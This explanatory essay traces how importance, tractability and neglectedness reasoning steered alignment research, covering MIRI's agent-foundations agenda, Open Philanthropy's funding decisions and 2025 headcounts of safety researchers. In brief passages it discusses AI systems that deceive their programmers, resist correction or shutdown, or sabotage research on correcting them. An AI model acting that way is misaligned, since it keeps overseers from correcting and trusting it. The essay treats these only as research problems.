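# How neglectedness and tractability arguments steered alignment research

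## Alignment research and the test of importance, tractability and neglectedness

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. The UK government, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), defines it more briefly as making sure that AI "acts as intended". Since 2014, many alignment researchers and funders have chosen problems partly by asking how much a problem matters, how far extra work would advance it and how few people already work on it. This approach comes from effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and time.

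Companies that build advanced AI have their own alignment teams, and some also fund outsiders. Mia Glaese, vice-president of research at OpenAI, said in remarks printed by Computer Weekly that the hardest problems need independent teams with different assumptions and approaches. Non-profits such as Redwood Research depend on grants, in Redwood's case from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. University researchers and governments work on alignment too. The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the science ministry. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Germany formally decided on 8 June 2026 to found an institute for AI safety and security.

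None of these bodies can work on everything. The Alignment Project, a grant programme of the AI Security Institute, opened in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its first round covered about 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each. Charitable funding is also uncertain. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that its next wave depends on two stock-market listings. Researchers' time is scarcer still, because three years spent on one problem cannot be spent on another, and some groups think few useful years remain. RESI, a new non-profit institute for the formal foundations of AI safety, describes a "limited window" for setting the architecture and norms that will surround superintelligence.

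### The formula

Holden Karnofsky devised the three-factor test around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the grantmaking project that became Open Philanthropy. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry in the effective altruism forum's reference pages, Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the test its quantitative form in late 2014, and the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours adopted it. Karnofsky's word for the third factor was "uncrowdedness"; "neglectedness" is now more common. Cotton-Barratt defined each factor as a ratio:

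- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra unit of resources

Multiplying the three ratios gives the good done per extra unit of resources, such as one more researcher or one more pound. The other terms cancel because the share of the problem solved is the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability, while the percentage increase in resources is the denominator of tractability and the numerator of neglectedness.

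If one research field has 10 researchers and another has 500, one more researcher enlarges the small field by 10% and the large one by 0.2%. Suppose that in both fields a 1% increase in researchers solves 0.1% of the problem, and that fully solving either problem is worth 1,000 units of good. The new researcher would then solve 1% of the small field's problem, worth 10 units, or 0.02% of the large field's, worth 0.2 units. Joining the large field does more good only if its importance and tractability, multiplied together, are more than 50 times those of the small field, for instance if it is ten times as important and more than five times as tractable.

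80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* converts the ratios into scores, with two points for every factor of ten, so that users can add instead of multiplying. The charity's staff are reasonably confident in a ranking when the totals differ by four points or more, and regard a difference of three or less as closer to a toss-up. The fiftyfold difference in crowding in the example above is worth about 3.4 points, which is below the four-point threshold if the two fields differ only in headcount.

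### Why an empty field might be a better bet

The formula holds for any problem because it is only algebra, but using headcount as a guide to value requires an assumption about how returns shrink as a field grows. The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem, whether the field grows from 10 researchers to 20 or from 500 to 1,000. If resources R solve a share k × ln(R) of the problem, one more unit solves about k/R. Tractability is then the constant k, and the value of an extra researcher is inversely proportional to the number already there.

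Cotton-Barratt derived this pattern in *Areas of endeavour* from a simple model of a research field. The field contains many problems whose difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude. Hard problems are on average worth no more than easy ones, and no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Suppose ten problems take a month of work each, ten take ten months and ten take a hundred. Researchers who begin with the easiest finish the first batch after 10 months of work, the second after another 100 and the third after another 1,000. Each batch yields roughly the same benefit, so every tenfold increase in effort adds roughly the same amount.

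The order of work mattered less than one might expect. Cotton-Barratt found roughly the same curve when researchers always chose the problem with the best ratio of benefit to cost. Returns fell more slowly when researchers knew nothing and worked on everything in parallel. In one run with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, the value of extra work dropped by a factor of about 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000 units of investment, where a logarithmic curve predicts 2. He also warned that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and alignment research was near its beginning in 2014.

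Paul Christiano, later one of the best-known alignment researchers, had made a different argument for neglected causes, based on values, in 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014). Suppose society spends on each good until the last pound buys equal value by society's own standards. A person who cares more than society does about one of those goods, and otherwise shares its preferences, will then get proportionally more value from a pound spent on it. Someone who cares ten times as much as the average person about animal suffering should expect roughly ten times the return from spending to reduce it. 80,000 Hours applies the same reasoning to future generations, whose interests it thinks society badly undervalues. Much of the case for working on AI risk has rested on those interests.

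Christiano applied the factor of K only to opportunities that society is almost willing to take up, a limit that later users of the argument have often dropped. An opportunity that nobody considers seriously has not been screened in this way and could be arbitrarily bad. 80,000 Hours similarly concedes that neglect is a good sign only when others have stayed away for bad reasons.

### Objections and replies

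Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, doubted that people apply the formula as written. He noted that the product of its factors equals expected value only under idealised definitions, which make the test useless as a quick rule of thumb. In practice, "neglected" can mean that promising work is going undone for lack of resources, that society cares less about a cause than you do, or that few people and little money are in the field. He pointed out that only the first meaning bears directly on expected value, but people tend to measure the other two because that is easier. Working out the value of one more person from a headcount also requires the scale and shape of the returns curve, which must be estimated separately.

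The algebra supports him. Let U(R) be the good done by resources R. Tractability then equals R × U′(R) divided by the value of a full solution, so both tractability and neglectedness depend on the size of the field. R drops out of tractability only when U(R) is logarithmic, and only then can the two factors be judged separately. The forum user sbehmer (2018) argued in *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* that diminishing returns do not guarantee that the more neglected of two causes is the better one. Returns fall as a given field grows, but a crowded field may have started with much higher returns.

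80,000 Hours defends splitting the test into three factors on the grounds that hardly anyone can directly estimate the good done by one more researcher, and the factors are easier to guess. This defence is fair as long as the guesses are independent. Lizka (2025), in *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, an essay on back-of-the-envelope uses of the test, worries that they often are not, and that the exercise becomes "conclusion-laundering", in which authors turn an opinion they already held into numbers.

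A field can also be too small to be productive. Saulius Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, reached this view after looking into obscure animal-welfare issues such as the treatment of baitfish. The first people in a new field have no earlier work to build on and no mentors, often have to found an organisation staffed by beginners, and must interest donors in a problem they have never heard of. In the discussion below the essay, Šimčikas quoted the philosopher Will MacAskill, who thinks returns follow an S-curve, rising at first and diminishing later. MacAskill gave the example of AI, where people who had never discussed the risks would at first have no idea what to do about them. He concluded, contrary to the usual use of neglectedness, that once a community has got a field started, it has a reason to stay and concentrate its effort there.

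Defenders reply that start-up costs belong under tractability, since a small increase in resources solves very little of a problem at that stage. Šimčikas accepted this, and added that the formula fails for a field with nobody in it, where any increase is infinite in percentage terms. One commenter proposed instead measuring the effect of the whole investment one is prepared to make, which may be large enough to get past the start-up costs. Early work also has the benefit of revealing whether a problem is easier than it looked. Šimčikas considered the objection minor and thought this information could outweigh it.

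Sasha Cooper's *Against neglectedness* (2017) raises the more awkward case of work that does little or no good until someone combines it all at the end. Some alignment research may be like this. Half of a proof that a system is safe, for example, does not provide half the benefit of a complete one. For such work, having many people already in the field could count in its favour, since they might be close to finishing.

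How much tractability affects the ranking of problems depends on how widely it varies. In the scoring tables of 80,000 Hours, importance spans eight orders of magnitude, neglectedness six and tractability four. Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) argues that tractability usually spans only about two. Kwa's baseline is a problem that one doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%, and Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved by a single doubling, and such problems are rare. If Kwa is right, importance and neglectedness decide most rankings. A field fifty times as crowded as another would need most of the hundredfold range to make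 up the difference through tractability alone.

Kwa allowed exceptions for problems that are impossible in theory, that have returns far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a plan for solving. Alignment may belong in the last group. One commenter cited a remark by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long worked on AI risk, that the institute saw no promising way to approach the core problem. Another commenter said that extreme neglect is itself evidence of hidden obstacles, which would make Kwa's rule least reliable for the most neglected problems.

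Lizka showed that the rule is easy to abuse. Someone can take a modest project and redraw its boundaries to include neighbouring problems that are a thousand times as important, but that nobody works on or can do anything about. Importance rises a thousandfold, while the number of people working on the problem barely changes. Under Kwa's rule, tractability falls by a factor of 100 at most, so the project now looks ten times better even though the money would fund the same work.

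Boundaries also cause trouble in the opposite direction, because a crowded problem can contain a neglected solution. Nuclear risk as a whole may get a reasonable amount of money while hardly anyone prepares for a nuclear winter. The remedy is to assess the neglected part as a separate problem and count only the benefits that work on it could bring. People easily forget to limit the benefits in this way, and they overrate a narrow specialism by combining its small headcount with the importance of the broad mission.

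### From whole causes to research problems

80,000 Hours built its version of the test to compare areas such as health in poor countries, solar energy and criminal justice reform. Using it to rank research problems within alignment is a further step, which has both advantages and drawbacks. Lizka considers the test most reliable for narrow, well-defined problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes. Two alignment problems are at least more alike than solar energy and criminal justice reform, and their importance can often be expressed as a reduction in the same risk.

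But what is called a research problem is often an approach to one. Interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, might solve a large part of the alignment problem or very little of it, however many people work on it. Lizka makes this point about alignment as a whole, arguing that no amount of technical research could bring the danger from rogue AI agents close to zero. Doubling the effort on a method achieves little if the method can solve only a small part of the problem, and the number of researchers using it does not show how much it can solve.

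Within a field, a research problem may also have only five people working on it, and 80,000 Hours grants that returns can increase at very small scales. Differences between individuals also matter more. The charity estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, which can outweigh the small field's fiftyfold advantage in the worked example. A gifted researcher who is especially suited to the crowded problem might therefore do better to join the 500 people working on it. Researchers who coordinate also have to decide how to spread the whole group across problems, which is a different question from which problem is best for the next person.

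Some relevant work is not labelled as alignment. 80,000 Hours usually counts only people who deliberately work on a problem, and lowers the tractability score if others have already tried the promising approaches for their own reasons. It has no general method for accounting for future effort, so it asks, as rules of thumb, whether markets or governments can be expected to solve the problem and whether someone else will step in if you do not. These questions can matter more than the current headcount in a field close to a fast-growing industry, and alignment researchers began using similar questions as filters in 2014.

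## The four filters of 2014 and the agent foundations research they chose

The filters appeared in a research agenda from MIRI, which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, the institute spent several years mainly writing and talking about the problems of AI safety, then changed its name in 2013 and made technical research its main work. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals its designers give it, how to specify goals that are good for people, and how to ensure the agent helps its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. Smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away, and nobody had a design for it that researchers could test, so Soares and Fallenstein needed a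 way to find problems that people could usefully study in advance. The research they chose, on what reasoning, deciding and having goals consist of, is called agent foundations.

### What the filters removed and what they kept

The agenda covered problems that Soares and Fallenstein thought were tractable, uncrowded, focused on alignment, and impossible to outsource to predecessors of the AI system that people eventually want to align.

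The researchers called a problem tractable if it was concrete and they could make progress on it immediately. Most work on aligning a real system cannot begin until somebody has designed it, so they looked for problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face. Solutions to these would be useful whether such systems arrived in ten years or in a hundred.

A problem counted as uncrowded only if it lacked abundant existing research and ordinary AI research seemed unlikely to solve it. Program verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software meets its specification, failed this filter because an active community already studied it. Soares and Fallenstein left it out even though they considered it "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs. The three-factor test would not necessarily have excluded it, because great importance can make up for crowding under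 that test but not under a filter.

A problem was focused if solving it would help people design aligned systems in particular, rather than intelligent systems in general. Far more effort was going into capability than alignment, and Soares and Fallenstein feared that developers might build powerful AI before anyone understood reliable reasoning well enough to align it. Later researchers developed this concern into a debate about whether safety work speeds up AI development.

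The outsourcing filter removed work that people could safely leave to AI systems. Soares and Fallenstein gave computer vision and language processing as examples. A capable automated engineer could improve both even if it started out poor at them, and most intelligent agents would have reason to do so, because understanding the world helps with almost any goal. Error-tolerant design stayed on the list because programmers cannot trust any work from an agent that has incentives to deceive them, including work on how to remove those incentives.

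None of these conditions measures importance. Soares and Fallenstein argued separately that the research was important, because where mistakes can kill people, certain theoretical insights have to come before the application. They acknowledged that in many fields the application had come first.

Six topics passed. Soares and Fallenstein grouped the first four on this list under the name "highly reliable agent designs":

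- **Realistic world-models:** how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself, and how it can find the things its goals refer to inside its model of that world.
- **Decision theory:** what makes an action the best one available, even when other agents are copies of the one deciding or can predict what it will do.
- **Logical uncertainty:** how to assign probabilities to claims that follow from what a reasoner already knows, but that it has not had time to work out.
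- **Vingean reflection** (after the writer Vernor Vinge): how an agent can have good reason to trust a successor more intelligent than itself, whose actions it cannot predict in detail.
- **Error tolerance:** how to design an agent that has no incentive to deceive its programmers or to resist when they correct it.
- **Value specification:** how a system can learn what people value from examples, without settling on a wrong rule that fits the same examples.

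Simple cases showed where existing theory failed. In a prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies of an agent, the copies must choose alike, so both do better if they cooperate. But standard causal reasoning treats the other copy's choice as fixed and recommends betrayal. Vingean reflection is limited by Kurt Gödel's theorem that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that relies on formal logic therefore cannot prove that a successor using the same logic will reason soundly. In work on error tolerance, the simple case was an off switch. Nobody could specify preferences that would make an agent shut down when someone pressed the switch without also giving it a reason to press the switch itself or to keep people away from it.

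### Logical uncertainty, filter by filter

Soares and Fallenstein introduced logical uncertainty with the example of a box that has one chute going in, two coming out and a complicated machine inside. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box can use ordinary probability to express doubt about where a ball will come out. This does not work for someone who has the full blueprint but too little time to trace the ball's path. The blueprint determines where the ball goes, and standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Nearly all practical reasoning is limited in this way, including any attempt to predict what a long program will do.

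The problem was tractable in the sense that researchers could reduce it to a mathematical question and tell when an answer failed. They replaced the box with sentences of formal logic and looked for a rule that gives each sentence a probability. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined a promising set of starting probabilities, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski then proved that no computer program could even approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein expected further progress soon on all their topics, though they were less sure that anyone could solve them fully. They also admitted that sentences of logic might not capture how a realistic agent reasons.

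Calling the problem uncrowded took more judgement. Logicians had been assigning probabilities to sentences since at least 1955, and the agenda cites work on the subject by several well-known AI researchers. Soares and Fallenstein still called their topics "certainly not very crowded", relying heavily on a forecast that developers might build very capable systems from poorly understood rules of thumb. Nobody would then need the theory for commercial or scientific success, and it might never be developed.

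The chosen research was weakest on focus. Soares and Fallenstein knew that some people thought logical uncertainty and decision theory sounded like general AI theory, and that a more intuitive list of problems would give more weight to constraining AI systems or teaching them values. They accepted that a good theory of logical uncertainty might help people build any kind of intelligent system, but said it would make aligned systems markedly easier to design, because designers could judge practical shortcuts against an ideal instead of relying on intuition. But they defined a focused problem as one whose solution was useful for alignment in particular, and logical uncertainty meets that definition only on a lenient reading.

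Their argument against delegation used an analogy with ordinary probability. People who understand probability theory can ask a machine to find better approximations to it, but without the theory they could only ask it to find good ways of revising its confidence, and they would have no clear standard for judging the answer. If logical uncertainty is similar, people have to supply the theory first. The analogy gives a stronger reason for people to state the problem themselves than to solve it themselves. Once researchers have written down the conditions that a good set of probabilities must meet, an AI system could take over much of the search for an algorithm, because people can check a proof that the algorithm meets those conditions without trusting the AI that wrote it.

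### The question that came before the filters

Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, restated the method in 2015 in *MIRI's Approach*. He now began by asking what people would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler, for example if they had enormous computing power and the AI's goal was very simple. He then kept the problems that were tractable, uncrowded and "critical", meaning that people could not safely hand them to a machine without solving them first.

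His main example was a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, with the goal of filling the universe with as much diamond as possible. Programmers would not know what code to write for it, though they would know how to make the same computer answer questions about pictures if an indestructible box supplied the questions and scored the answers. The question-answering program would treat every possible computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that conflicted with its experience, and give the answers that the remaining hypotheses predicted would score best. It would never have to look inside a hypothesis, but a diamond-maker would, because it has to find and count the carbon atoms in its model of the world and keep track of them after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles.

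Soares divided AI's open problems into those that people could solve with unlimited computing power and those that they could not solve even then. Most AI researchers worked on the first kind, and MIRI chose the second. He compared the situation to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play it perfectly by searching through every sequence of moves, and a practical program beat the world champion 46 years later. That program did not search every sequence, but its designers needed Shannon's concepts.

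Soares described the filters as "usually uncontroversial". The claim he called controversial was that his opening question would reliably turn up problems whose solutions make future AI safer, whatever its design. He was right about the criteria in the abstract, since few people would defend research on problems that are hopeless, already well covered or easily left to machines. But researchers can accept a criterion and still disagree about which problems meet it. His list had also become easier to accept, because it no longer included focus and "uncrowded" now meant only that ordinary research on AI capabilities was unlikely to address the problem.

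Like one of the filters, the opening question favored uncrowded problems. If most AI researchers study problems they already know how to solve in principle, then a search for problems that nobody could solve even in principle will mostly find ones that few AI researchers study. Being uncrowded is then no extra evidence that these problems are worth solving. That evidence had to come from the analogy with chess, but Soares himself noted that researchers were improving deep neural networks without knowing why they worked so well. If developers could build highly capable systems this way, the case for the missing theory depended entirely on whether people would need it to make those systems safe.

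### Doubts about importance and doubts about progress

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the agenda in 2016, while deciding whether to fund MIRI. The institute chose five of its best results from the previous 18 months, four of them on logical uncertainty. The technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, and Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who both later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Two of the advisers read each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed some of the same papers. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the process ended with a day-long meeting. The reviewers judged the problems' relevance to reducing risk separately from MIRI's progress on them.

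The advisers generally did not believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its low estimate of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if done well. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

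Reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. One exception was a paper on a computer system that reasons about its own proofs, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. MIRI had predicted that, without much longer discussions, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the reviews are weak evidence about tractability. Open Philanthropy knew of the prediction but saw no compelling alternative way to measure progress.

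Low scores on both counts would normally end an application, but Open Philanthropy still granted MIRI $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Neglectedness was a large part of the reason for the grant. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, hardly anyone was clearly qualified to assess its research, and traditional funders were less likely to support it than most other work in the area. A grant could therefore be very valuable if the research had more potential than it seemed to. Open Philanthropy also wanted more variety in the field and to recognise MIRI's early writing on alignment. These reasons did little to settle the amount, since staff thought they could make a case for anything from nothing to $1.5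 million a year.

Dewey published his own reasoning in 2017, which covered only the four topics in highly reliable agent design. He thought there was about a 10% chance that this research, once mature, would significantly help people to build aligned AI. His doubts were almost all about importance. He could find no case in which engineers had used a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to design or repair a real AI system. The best-known description of this kind is Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. Dewey also thought it more promising to train AI systems on examples of human reasoning and on people's judgements of it. If that worked, he thought MIRI's theories would add little.

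Dewey treated the agenda's lack of support as a reason both for and against a grant. He had expected more AI researchers to champion the work if it was very promising, so their absence lowered his estimate of its value. But it also meant that other funders would probably ignore the work, so a grant was more likely to make a difference. Dewey seems to have given the missing support modest weight as evidence against the work. He put the chance that the theories would apply to advanced AI at about 25%, and his estimate of their usefulness was still about 20% after he accounted for the missing support. It fell to 10% when he considered the alternatives. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size to keep the option open, and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

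Soares accepted most of Dewey's account of MIRI's case. He agreed that AIXI had had little practical influence, but thought this was because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He preferred to cite Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes as examples of useful basic theory. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons about the physical world has to cope with it, and because understanding such reasoning would help with many kinds of failure. Soares did not link it to one particular disaster that he expected. Small early mistakes could also be very hard to undo. He gave the example of a decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes.

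Soares and Dewey disagreed most clearly about timing. Soares thought developers would find it particularly hard to work out late in a project how to direct a system's reasoning at the right problems. Dewey expected that if developers lacked this understanding, earlier and weaker systems would fail in some informative ways, and researchers concerned with alignment would notice. He did not think this was guaranteed, since some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems. If Dewey was right, people could wait for those failures before investing heavily in theory.

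Part of the difficulty was that MIRI's supporters gave several reasons for the work. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) separates four of them. The most modest is that the research has some value for safety, though not necessarily more than other work. Another is that people have no hope of aligning advanced AI until they are less confused about agency. The other two are more ambitious. One is that the research would produce a theory precise enough to build an aligned agent from scratch, and the other is that the theory would be precise enough to predict the behaviour of any AI system, however its developers made it. A theory that explained every AI system would be enormously important, but it is also the least tractable goal. Researchers could reduce their confusion much sooner, but they would find it hard to show that this had made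 any particular system safer.

### The money, the main result and the deadline

MIRI had not yet written up one of the five results in the review, logical induction. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues released it later in 2016, and it answered much of the agenda's question about how to reason under logical uncertainty. Their algorithm treats probabilities as market prices for logical sentences. It updates the prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The algorithm was never meant for practical use and is far too slow for it.

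The result also brought MIRI more funding. A machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy regarded as outstanding reviewed it very favourably, and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gave this review as a main reason for Open Philanthropy's new grant of $3.75 million over three years. The grant raised Open Philanthropy's support from $500,000 to an average of $1.25 million a year, about half of MIRI's budget. On balance, its advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research's value, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable. In February 2019 it granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019).

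MIRI was already moving its main effort to a largely secret programme, begun in 2017. The programme sought new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the kind of machine learning then taking over the field. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) included Soares's judgement that the programme had "largely failed", though he did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind it. Agent foundations research, which this judgement did not cover, had continued on a smaller scale. Its results that year included Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may lie outside every hypothesis under consideration.

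But Soares gave one reason in 2020 that also applied to agent foundations. He wrote that alignment researchers were working to a deadline and should give up on lines of work that were moving too slowly to meet it. By the time of its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI had made public communication and policy change its top priority. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

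The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had originally sponsored the team, but as AI advanced, both had come to doubt that such work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both. Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He was now without a job and asking the public for donations.

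A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) argued that a halt to AI development is worth having because people can use the extra time, and that unsolved problems like those in the agenda are an obvious use for it. If MIRI's policy campaign succeeded, the deadline that had counted against the research would move back. This is a good argument for the value of the research, but an institute that thinks a halt unlikely might still do best to spend its own money on making one happen, particularly if other funders can support the theorists.

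### How each filter has held up

Soares and Fallenstein were right that people could make immediate progress, and logical induction is the best evidence. But in 2014 a problem counted as tractable if researchers could start on it, whether or not they could finish by a particular date. Solutions were supposed to be useful whether advanced AI took ten years or a hundred. A finished theory would be, but researchers are much less likely to finish one in ten years. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers asked what the research would be worth if deep learning succeeded within 20 years. MIRI's leaders came to a similar doubt as they saw how fast AI was advancing. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. That is evidence of intellectual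 influence, but nobody has yet shown that the ideas made an AI system safer.

The forecast that the problems would stay uncrowded has come true for only some of the six topics. Agent foundations in the narrower sense is still a small field. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* describes a five-day meeting at Carnegie Mellon in March 2025, planned for 30 to 40 people. Iliad, which organises conferences on mathematical approaches to alignment, planned for about 35 at the next one, according to *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*. Decision theory and logical induction were on the programme. Iliad's broader gathering in August 2026 was for more than 100 people, but *Announcing ILIAD 2026* lists agent foundations as one subject among several.

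By contrast, other researchers took up error tolerance and value specification. By 2017 Dewey could point to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where researchers and students were publishing on both, and to its founder Stuart Russell, who had made aligning AI with human values a central theme of his work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists groups at Google DeepMind, Oxford and elsewhere that study how AI systems can learn rewards safely, with a rough estimate of 20 to 70 full-time researchers. It also covers assistance games, mathematical models of an AI that helps a person while uncertain about what the person wants.

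This difference helps to explain why the other four topics stayed small. Part of the reason may be that MIRI worked outside universities and, in Open Philanthropy's view, communicated in ways that put off mainstream researchers. That cannot be the whole explanation, because academics took up error tolerance and value learning from the same agenda. Dewey made this argument in 2017 and took it as a sign that the neglected topics were less promising. But the two topics that academics took up also suit the methods machine learning researchers already use, so a student can more easily get a publishable result from them. Researchers may therefore have avoided the other four because they were harder to start on, regardless of how valuable a solution would be.

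A funder should treat a difficult problem differently from one of low value. If a problem is important but hard, more researchers or more time could still lead to progress, and the small size of the field is a reason to join it. If solving the problem would not make AI safer, neglect is no reason to fund it. Open Philanthropy's reviewers mostly objected that the research had low value, while MIRI's leaders gave up because of difficulty and lack of time. A funder could not have told these two diagnoses apart from the number of people working on the problem. Even the favourable review of logical induction only partly distinguished them. It gave Open Philanthropy better evidence of the quality of MIRI's mathematics and more confidence that the research might prove extremely valuable, but the funder remained sceptical overall.

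On focus, Soares and Fallenstein worried that theories of reasoning might help the builders of powerful AI as much as those trying to align it. Dewey found no AI system that anyone had designed or repaired with a complete theory of this kind, which suggests that this had not happened by 2017. But research that nobody applies doesn't make AI safer either, so the agenda deserves little credit for doing well on this filter.

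The outsourcing filter combined two worries about delegating research to AI systems, which apply to different topics. For error tolerance, the worry is that an AI system with incentives to avoid correction could sabotage research on how to correct it. For logical uncertainty, the worry was that people would not know precisely what to ask for. Logical induction reduced that problem by giving a precise standard for good reasoning, so researchers can now give AI systems better-defined tasks in this area than they could in 2014. They cannot delegate research on agents that accept correction until they have an AI system whose work on the subject they can trust or check.

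## Counting how crowded each alignment problem is

Soares and Fallenstein called their topics uncrowded largely because of a forecast about what other researchers would do. But the three-factor formula requires a number for neglectedness. People have estimated this number by counting staff at known organisations, counting papers, and estimating the effort behind each research agenda. The results can differ widely. AI control, the study of how to get useful work from AI systems that may be trying to sabotage it, has about 2% of the field's staff in one count and 0.1% of its papers in another.

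### Staff at named organisations

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. His unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), so two half-time researchers count as one person. He searched for organisations on the web and with an AI research tool, then looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The number for each organisation is, in his words, an "intuitive guess". His revised table lists 70 organisations, of which 67 were still active, with 604 FTEs between them. He gave each organisation a single category, and the active ones add up as follows:

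| Category | Active FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations of AI systems | 100 |
| Safety of large language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| AI control | 11 |
| Alignment of several interacting AI systems | 11 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |
| Eight smaller categories | 30 |

The figure has doubled since 2022 partly because the older count covered fewer organisations. The organisations in the new table that already existed in 2022 account for 386 FTEs, which would put the growth at 56%. But McAleese assumed that every organisation had always had its present staff, which would mean Google DeepMind had 30 safety researchers when it began in 2010. McAleese's model gave about 50 people in the whole field in 2015. A commenter who was around the field then would have guessed at most 30,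 and McAleese agreed that his number was too high. The real growth since 2022 is probably between 56% and 100%.

Other commenters thought the current total was too low. One noticed that McAleese's revision had raised his estimates for past years, as if he kept finding people who had already been working for years. If that pattern continues, the true figure for 2025 is 50% to 100% higher than his. McAleese replied that some of the change came from his new assumption about staffing. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the table counts employment at AI safety organisations and leaves out university researchers who do the same work without using the label. Several Chinese groups were also missing. The table lists 10 FTEs at the Center, but this researcher put the number at about 18.

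The company figures also surprised readers. McAleese listed 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. He tried to include only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that many other employees might contribute part-time.

### What one more researcher adds

By this count, one more person increases the number of people working on agent foundations by 12.5%, or on interpretability by 0.8%. If returns are logarithmic and the two problems are equally important and tractable, that person does about 15 times as much good in agent foundations as in interpretability. This equals a difference of 2.4 points on the 80,000 Hours scale, well below the charity's four-point threshold.

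The ratio is also sensitive to how people are counted. McAleese allowed only one category per organisation, so all 40 of Anthropic's people appear under interpretability, although the company also works on other alignment problems. If half of them belong elsewhere, the ratio drops to about 13. Errors in the agent foundations count matter far more, because it contains only 8 FTEs, from three groups with five, two and one members. Adding eight independent researchers would halve the ratio. The Carnegie Mellon meeting of March 2025 had places for 30 to 40 people. If 30 people worked on agent foundations full time, a newcomer to that field would have only four times the effect of a newcomer to interpretability.

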